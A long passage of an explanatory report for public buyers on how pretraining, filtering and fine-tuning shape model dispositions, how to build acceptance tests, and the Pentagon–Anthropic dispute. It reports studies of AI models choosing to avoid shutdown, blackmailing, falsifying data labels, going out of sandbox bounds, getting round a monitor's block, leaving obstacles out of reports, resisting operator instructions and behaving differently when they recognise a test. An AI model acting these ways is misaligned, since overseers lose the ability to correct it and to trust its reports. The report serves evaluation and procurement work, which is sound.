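In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced safety material, using the same kinds of data and models of the same size. They introduced it at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, or after 60%, and trained the models only on safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were generally safest, and starting at about 20% worked best after mathematics fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning was best only with the software that uses warning tags. Models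 that started later were also trained on less safety material, but more of it didn't consistently make a model safer.

A larger experiment is more encouraging for buyers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added machine-written documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations, making up about 1% of the training data. They then tested the models by offering two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. Before post-training, the model without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with them did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

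Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in a final billion tokens of training, with half of those tokens coming from the new documents. After post-training, and apparently without that prompt, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout. The late addition would cost less than $250 in compute at Denain and Wu's prices, while Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch costs about $35,000. A buyer with a base model could therefore get most of this benefit without repeating pretraining.

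The test used short multiple-choice questions, and the post-training included no RL. But the effect of constitutional midtraining on blackmail by Nemotron-3-Super also survived later fine-tuning. Together, the two results suggest that a property can last even if it isn't added at the very start of training.

### Knowledge the developer left out

The evidence for early intervention is stronger when the aim is for a model not to know something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents without noticeably harming the models' other abilities.

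The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, but the models had still learned relatively little after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid that suppression but had no such effect on the filtered models.

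O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. This would explain why Maini and colleagues got a worse result by training only on the safest text. It also gives the housing office a reason to remove tenants' names from case files before training on them, because trying to make the model forget the names afterwards would be less reliable.

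Later work supports the value of filtering but questions why it works. *DETER* (2026), which summarises this research, reports that removing individual tokens rather than whole documents becomes more effective in larger models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and reports that an unfiltered model, once its weights were rewritten in a form that gave the same answers, relearned the subject more slowly than a filtered one. So missing information may not be the only reason the filtered models learned slowly.

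A developer can also undo filtering. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), it could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently. A buyer with a legitimate need for a filtered subject could ask to buy such a version from the developer.

### Whether models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a reason why later training might wear off. They treat training as a way of compressing text, in which the model fits large datasets more firmly than small ones. When someone trains the model further, their theory predicts:

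change in the model's fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of that dataset

Suppose a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and the housing office added 3 million tokens of advice conversations. The pretraining data is 5 million times larger. Taken literally, the formula therefore predicts that further training would disturb the model's fit to the advice 5 million times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The theory rests on strong simplifying assumptions, so this number indicates only the direction of the expected effect, not its size.

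In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on negative reviews. The models that had seen the most positive examples became negative fastest, and the shift slowed as they approached their original behaviour. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similarly rapid return to the starting point, however long the first round of training had lasted.

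But training a model on the opposite of what it has just learned is a severe test. Tice and colleagues ran one closer to ordinary customisation. They trained their finished models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the models stayed roughly as aligned as they were after post-training. This contradicts the idea that models generally drift back to their earlier behaviour, although the extra training used the same question format as the test.

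Post-training can also produce durable behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes RL that rewarded beneficial traits. Prompts designed to steer the model towards harm affected it less than they affected a model trained with the same amount of compute but without that reward. The paper also reports better resistance to harmful fine-tuning. For the housing office, this means that a disposition learned late isn't necessarily fragile, although training that contradicts it is a serious threat.

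### What ordinary fine-tuning damages

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken an aligned model's safety even when the user didn't intend it to. In 2024, He and colleagues looked for the harmless-seeming fine-tuning examples that weakened safety the most.

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse. Fine-tuning on mathematics teaches the model to start solving immediately, and it may carry that habit over to requests it should refuse. This could also explain why Maini and colleagues saw damage from training on mathematics, while Tice and colleagues saw little from training on multiple-choice questions and programming. Maini and colleagues measured written answers to harmful requests, where the opening words matter more than when a model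 chooses between two options.

The problem persists in newer models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites work from the same year that found reduced safety after both further post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). People with access to a model's weights can also remove its safeguards deliberately.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less compliant. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tested whether models would follow an operator's legitimate instruction to depart from their usual policy. The models resisted the instruction on some decisions, and LoRA fine-tuning sometimes made the resistance worse. An office that customises a model could therefore make it less likely to follow a new rule in the system prompt.

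A small share of bad fine-tuning examples can largely undo an added property. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a model trained on documents about a trading charter put the charter ahead of profit in 90% of test cases, but in only 13% when 2% of its fine-tuning examples favoured profit. If the office fine-tuned its model on case files, and staff had guessed at an entitlement in two of every hundred, those files could similarly undo the model's training to admit doubt.

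Forgetting affects skills as well as values. Training one small model to be kind made it repeat more misconceptions, and training on documents about good traits could make Gemini lose its ability to use tools. Testing only the new behaviour would not have revealed either loss.

### Behaviours that change together

Fine-tuning can also introduce behaviour that nobody put in the training examples. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier cases. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to coding, an effect called emergent misalignment. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2026 that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more likely to flatter or agree with users. A housing office that asks for a warmer model might get one that gives in more easily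 when a tenant insists on a wrong figure.

Good pretraining may not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs didn't protect models against it.

To study how such links form, Hahm and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two habits and mixed them with general web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The researchers trained two released models on this mix, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The models also began urging users to let their friendships fade.

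The habit missing from the fine-tuning examples rose from 0% of answers to between 23% and 93% across three characters and both models, which had 9 billion and about 20 billion parameters. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning produced it alone. When the researchers instead taught the 9-billion-parameter model a similar habit that the documents hadn't linked to the character, such as explaining science like a teacher, the missing habit appeared in at most 10% of answers.

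The links could also form chains. The researchers added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning the model on the rubber-duck style then made it recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. Even without this fine-tuning, a system prompt that asked only for Ducky's style produced the advice against friendships in 45% of answers.

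Each rate comes from ten questions, each asked ten times, and the characters were much stranger than any an office would write. The experiment shows that these links are possible, but not how often they occur in realistic training data. That possibility is still a reason to check the stories an office uses to teach its constitution. If the caseworker in those stories is patient with tenants and also rounds uncertain figures up, later training the model to be patient could also make it round figures up.

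### Overwriting a developer's choice

An organisation with a model's weights can reverse a disposition the developer built in, as the retraining of DeepSeek R1 in 2025 shows. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January of that year. R1 often refused questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or answered with the Chinese government's position.

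In February, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. Perplexity said its experts had identified about 300 censored topics and it had collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It trained the model on factual answers to those prompts. Human reviewers and language models then checked the model's answers to more than 1,000 test questions for evasion. Perplexity reported that the model no longer avoided these subjects and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning.

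Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, in April. It trained the model on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where people had reported bias, and 110,000 examples about safety. Microsoft said the model answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, about the same as R1 1776, and produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original.

Both companies tested their own products, and a model can answer a question and still give a slanted account. The tests are also weak evidence about topics nobody thought to list. Microsoft warned that its model might retain biases from the original. Both versions kept DeepSeek's architecture and pretraining, so neither would satisfy a buyer who requires a model trained outside China. The retraining appears to have worked for a buyer who only wants straight answers on known subjects, but it took far more examples than a housing office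 is likely to have.

### Limiting the damage

Mixing general data into the new training is the best-supported precaution against forgetting. It prevented most of the language loss in the experiment with captioned images and helped preserve Gemini's ordinary abilities. But it doesn't prevent every side effect. Hahm and colleagues mixed web text into their character documents, and the unwanted links still formed.

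General data also won't necessarily preserve the office's principles. Ordinary instruction training erased the advantage of the model trained on compassion for animals, so the office should include examples of its own values in every later round. It should also look for examples that contradict them, given how much damage 2% did in the trading experiment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes choosing training examples automatically, based on the idea that the most damaging ones are those where the aligned model's own answer differs most from the answer it is being taught. But an office might need some of those examples, because the model's answers will also differ from what a new benefit rule requires.

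Rofin and colleagues found that making smaller adjustments to the weights can also reduce forgetting. LoRA has a practical advantage too, because the office can restore the original model by removing the added matrices. But *Alignment Inertia* found that LoRA doesn't guarantee that the customised model will behave well.

The office should retest the model after every round of training, including on behaviour the training wasn't meant to change. Asking the model about its principles isn't enough. In the trading experiment, the model that had switched to profit still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

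Tests before fine-tuning can be equally misleading. Maini and colleagues' models looked similar until they were trained on mathematics, and Hahm and colleagues' models showed their hidden behaviours only after further training or a particular prompt. An office choosing between two open-weight models could therefore fine-tune a copy of each on the kind of data it expects to use, such as a sample of its case files, and compare the results. It should also keep the checkpoint from before each round of training so it can revert if a test fails.

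## Testing whether the property is there

The housing office needs an acceptance test to choose between models or to know when to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The test needs a fixed set of cases, a rule for scoring the answers and a pass mark. The office should settle all three before it trains a model or watches a vendor's demonstration. Otherwise it may choose a pass mark that its favourite product happens to meet.

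### Turning the requirement into observable claims

To score whether "the model is honest with tenants", the office has to turn it into claims that a reader can check in an answer. For example, if the file doesn't show the tenant's income, the answer should give no amount, name the missing fact and explain how to get a decision. Two members of staff can then score the same 50 answers separately. If they often disagree, the claim is too vague.

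The office also needs test cases with complete files, where the model should give a figure that matches the benefits calculator. Without them, a model that never commits to a figure would get full marks. The Gemini version that asked for clarification when given "What is 1+1?" would have passed a test of only ambiguous questions.

For images, the office could use pairs of scanned rent statements that are identical except for the balance. A model that reads the scan will change its answer, while one that guesses from typical rents won't.

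### Comparing versions

A score means little without something to compare it with. The office should run the same cases on several versions.

| Version | What it tells the office |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model, without the principles | How much of the behaviour the model already has |
| Same model with the principles in its system prompt | What prompting adds |
| Prompted model with filters, retrieval or a reviewer | What the wrapper adds |
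| Model fine-tuned on the principles, without them in the prompt | Whether the new weights produce the behaviour by themselves |
| Model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary text | Whether any further training would have had the same effect |
| Another model whose developer trained it for the property | What the office could buy instead |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains part of such a comparison. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplace software, where they had chances to make unauthorised purchases or leak data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases, and in 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions, did so in 3.4% of cases without the policy and 3.0% with it. The policy prevented more than half of the older model's failures,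 but the newer model did better without it than the older one did with it. Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of that training alone. The office can measure that effect better by comparing copies of one model.

The office should also test the complete product its staff will use. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in OpenAI-specific software, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Settings can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

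### Choosing the cases

Test cases that resemble the training examples show only that the behaviour appears. To test whether it generalises, the office needs situations of a different kind. Holding back a random sample of the questions isn't enough, because the test will contain near-copies of the training examples. If the training covered tenants' questions, the test could use benefits forms, internal emails and caseworkers' requests for advice. OpenAI applied the same idea to jailbreaks by taking half of the prompts in each of its fixed tests from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data.

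Long tasks need their own cases and a stricter score. The office should count a conversation as a failure if any reply in it breaks the rule. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The share of 20-reply conversations with at least one failure is then:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Testing single questions would have shown only the 1%. In practice, the chance probably rises as the tenant keeps pushing, so the real figure could be worse.

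The last group covers conflicting instructions, such as when a tenant claims that a supervisor has approved a guess. The wording of the rule can greatly change the result in these cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The office should therefore check important rules both when they are stated, which tests obedience, and when they are not, which comes closer to testing judgement.

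The office should also rerun a sample of ordinary work, including calculations, tool use and plain questions that the model used to answer well. A customised model that can no longer look up a tenancy record fails the test, even if it admits doubt whenever it should.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model passes all of n independent cases. The highest failure rate still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that satisfies:

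(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 3,000, it could be as high as about 0.1%. For an office that answers 100,000 questions a year, those rates would mean about 1,000 and 100 bad answers a year.

Rare failures do occur in current models. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A test of 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of finding nothing:

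(1 − 0.0017)^300 ≈ 0.60

With 3,000 runs, the chance of finding nothing would have been under 1%.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. If the office writes 30 situations and rewords each one ten times, the answers to one situation will tend to succeed or fail together. With r as the correlation between those answers and m as the number of versions per situation, statisticians use this approximation:

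effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 300 answers are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to more than 5%. The limit also applies only to the kind of case tested, so three thousand questions about rent arrears would leave the failure rate on succession rights unknown.

Comparing two versions takes more cases than people tend to expect. If one fails 3% of the time and the other 1%, the usual approximation is:

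cases per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With 765 cases each, the office would expect about 23 failures from one version and 8 from the other. With only 100 cases, the worse version would have one failure or none about a fifth of the time, so it could easily look as good as the better one.

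If the office only has to check one product against a fixed limit, it can use fewer cases. For example, it could run 500 and accept the product if no more than 8 fail. A product with a true failure rate of 3% would pass about 3.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% about 93% of the time.

Small losses of ordinary ability are even harder to detect. By the same formula, the office would need about 1,770 cases per version to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%. Running the same cases on both versions reduces this number, because the office can focus on the cases where the results differ.

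Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 sandbox scenarios, and Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 went out of bounds in 3.1% of them and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, a difference of about four scenarios. By the same arithmetic, reliably establishing a gap that small would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model, so it isn't a reason for a buyer to prefer one model to the other.

Running 3,000 questions with the office's rules attached costs about $33 at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices. Scoring costs more, since staff who spend five minutes on each answer would need 250 hours. A second model can do most of the scoring, provided staff check a sample that includes answers it passed. If this model catches only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%.

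### Repeating the test

The office should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, as well as after its own fine-tuning. Results can change greatly between versions. Mythos 5.1 went out of bounds in 21% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, about seven times as often as Mythos 5.2.

Updates can also make a model worse in some respects. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models that followed GPT-6 Astra did about as well as Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also observed that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. An office that relies on an agent to report a missing document would care about the omissions even if every headline score had improved.

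A buyer may have little time to retest. OpenAI's six-month notice period covers only generally available models. Specialised variants get at least three months, and OpenAI says preview models may get only about two weeks.

The buyer also can't count on the supplier to host the test. OpenAI had a hosted service, Evals, where customers could store test cases and run them against its models. In June 2026 it announced that it was retiring Evals. It made existing tests read-only on 31 October and scheduled both Evals and OpenAI's stored, reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November. A customer who kept both there and didn't move them risked losing the test along with the prompt it tested.

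OpenAI directs these customers to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. Whatever tool the office uses, it should keep its own copies of the cases, prompts, scoring instructions and past answers, with the exact model version and settings for each run. It can then run the same test on a different supplier's model or on an open-weight model hosted on its own machines.

### When a pass comes from training to the test

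A model can pass a test because someone fixed only the behaviour being tested, as happened when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of its blackmail test.

To reduce this risk, OpenAI wrote some of its tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training. One test begins just after a second model has blocked an agent's action as unsafe. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In a similar test, where the obstacle is a software warning such as a message denying access, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The first test alone could therefore mislead a buyer into thinking that Astra always respects a refusal. OpenAI cautions that the lack of failures in a test doesn't prove the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

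The housing office can copy the method by having someone who isn't involved in the training write part of the test and keep it from the vendor. Once anyone has used a test case to diagnose or improve the model, the office should treat that case as training material and replace it with a new one.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which had made it harder to test them reliably before release.

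Later system cards show that models now often mention in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the first of those settings. Because of Astra's high awareness of evaluation, and because Apollo had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

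Anthropic also looks for cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. It examines the model's internal activity and has a judge score whether awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

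The best direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is from 2025. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that a situation was fake, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests seems to explain some, but not all, of its improvement over them.

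Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in a test after correctly concluding that they were simulated, but the UK AI Security Institute couldn't determine whether that conclusion contributed to the attacks. If it did, the test would overstate what the model would do to real targets. But the Institute notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds.

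One response is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had its new model, Astra, write that turn. Another model imitated the software tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge shown an original and a simulated version mistook Astra's simulated version for the original 42.6% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the rate would have been 50%.

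This made the tests more realistic, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, although the exclusion catches only awareness that the models put into words.

The housing office could replay last year's questions in the same way, replacing tenants' names with plausible ones. Better still, the model could draft answers to live questions for a month while staff sent their own, and the office could compare the two. An ordinary question about arrears probably looks much less like a test than an invitation to blackmail someone does, so the model's ability to recognize tests may distort the office's results less than a developer's. Realism matters most in the contrived cases,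 such as the supervisor's supposed approval.

### What answers can't show about training history

Because behaviour doesn't reliably reveal a model's training history, an office with a requirement about that history needs evidence about the training itself.

Researchers have tried to infer a model's training data from its outputs. Membership inference, for example, tests whether a model predicts a particular text unusually well. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that such methods barely beat random guessing in most settings. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is stronger evidence that the text was in its training data, but a model that fails to reproduce a book may still have been trained on it.

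System cards are the most accessible evidence. In the training section of GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI says little more than that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it teaches the model its Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples. That public statement from the developer is useful to a buyer who wants a model trained on a written account of good conduct, but it doesn't identify the examples. The training section also omits when the model first learned from images.

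Commentators have complained that such cards now contain less about training. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a 2025 newsletter article, says they were meant to cover architecture and training data but had come to deal mostly with safety tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's latest card, found no meaningful difference between the card's training summary and earlier ones. A buyer who relies on a card should also save a dated copy, because the developer may revise the card. OpenAI revised Astra's on three dates in the month it came out.

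The EU's public summaries of training content give more detail about data. The European Commission's template covers the types of data used, such as text, images and sound, with a rough size for each, as well as large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. The summaries are chiefly for copyright holders, but a buyer can use them to disprove a claim. If a summary lists scraped websites, a vendor will struggle to maintain that the model learned only from licensed data. A summary with no entry that contradicts the vendor's claim proves much less, because it needn't name every source. A summary can also show that the developer used images, but not whether they were included from the start of pretraining.

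Transparency indices give less direct evidence of how a model was trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. An index can help a buyer or policymaker decide which developer to question first, but a high score doesn't verify the disclosures or show that a particular model has the required training history.

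Independent reviewers can see things that customers can't, but they have mostly studied behaviour. Apollo had two days of high-volume access to Astra with its reasoning visible. thezvi notes that the evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so a buyer should check which checkpoint a review covers. A reviewer with access to training records could also determine, for example, whether images were in the first pretraining mixture or whether the developer used a constitution to produce the post-training data. The buyer would still have to trust the reviewer, who would have to trust that the records were complete.

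Proof of training data, an idea set out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), would reduce the need to trust the developer. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats some stretches of training and checks that each one leads from one checkpoint to the next, allowing for small differences between chips. If the developer had used other data in one of those stretches, the resulting weights shouldn't match the next checkpoint.

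Checking everything would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier has to sample. If undeclared data affected only one of 100 stretches of training and the verifier repeated ten at random, it would have a 10% chance of repeating the affected one. The verifier also needs the developer's data and code, which leading companies treat as secrets. The method would suit a regulator, or an auditor working inside the developer, better than a housing office. An office that wants to check a model's training history itself would do better with an open model whose developer has released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights.

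## What public buyers have demanded of trained-in behaviour

A housing office can test a model and reject it, but it is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to train one differently. The US federal government has far more buying power, and in 2026 it tried to use that power. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on military use of Claude. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, wrote contract terms meant to secure "unbiased AI".

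### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

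Anthropic's main argument on weapons was that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that existing law doesn't account for what AI can do with information about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the new term, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws that Congress had passed to protect government systems from suppliers who might tamper with them. The designation barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, including as a subcontractor.

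After Anthropic sued, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, shifted the argument to the model itself. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he told CNBC Claude had a "different policy preference" baked into it. He pointed to Claude's constitution and said soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour.

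Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, so the document can affect answers that no usage policy mentions. But the constitution is weak evidence about the models the Pentagon was using. Drew Breunig's *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

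The government's account in court also suggests that the contract mattered more than the training. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes a filing in which the government said it would not have taken these actions if Anthropic had agreed to its term. Signing would not have changed Claude's weights or any policy preference in them.

### Contract limits and trained behaviour

The limits on Claude differed in what it would take to remove them, though people debating them publicly often treated them all as the same kind of thing.

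| Kind of limit | Example from the dispute | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | A new agreement |
| Software around the model | Filters on commercial Claude that can step in when they detect harmful activity | Different software or settings |
| Trained disposition | Commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material | Usually further training, which only Anthropic can do |
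| Missing capability | Anthropic's view that Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare | A more capable model |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. An analyst who asked for help with a prohibited task would have broken the agreement, but Claude might still have answered, depending on its training. Deleting the policy's ban on autonomous weapons would not have made Claude any better at telling soldiers from civilians.

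In 2025, the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The refusals could have come from Claude's training, the filters around it, or both. The problem was practical rather than a dispute over who makes military decisions, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

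Anthropic makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national-security customers. The Pentagon has used them through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic says it trained them to handle classified material better than commercial Claude does. They also have different safeguards. One tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Little else is public about how Anthropic trained these models, so it is hard to say how much the constitution influences them compared with commercial Claude.

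### Whether Anthropic could change a model it had delivered

In the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic told the court that it has no back door or remote kill switch. Once the Pentagon deploys a model on a classified network, Anthropic can't log in to change it, and the model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can therefore influence the model only before deployment.

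Michael later listed ways Anthropic might still affect a model after delivering it. The company replied that its engineers could reach a delivered model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and that they would then work under the Pentagon's supervision.

To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version and replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each version before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This protects the Pentagon from unannounced changes, a protection that ordinary API customers don't always have. But it also means that the Pentagon has to wait for a new version if it wants a different disposition.

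During the California case, the government stopped relying on the kill-switch theory and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. Judge Rita Lin was not persuaded, because the government had no evidence that its testing would miss such a change, and it could decide when to adopt a new version. On 27 August, she ruled that the designation under the narrower of the two laws was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

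The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority was more worried about future versions of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today".

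This is a problem for any buyer of a closed model, including the housing office. A frozen copy keeps the behaviour the buyer tested but gradually becomes outdated, while a newer version includes whatever the developer has trained into it since. Testing each new version reduces the risk but could miss a deliberately hidden change.

The majority was less convincing about the two disputed limits. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some requests, but that doesn't show that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse these two uses, or planned to.

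The majority also held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant under the broader law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage and did not mean to cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

That designation remained in force at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by late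 November, although Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing.

### Federal rules on "unbiased AI"

The Pentagon was negotiating with the company that had trained the model, but most agencies buy AI products from integrators, which makes it harder for them to demand anything about training.

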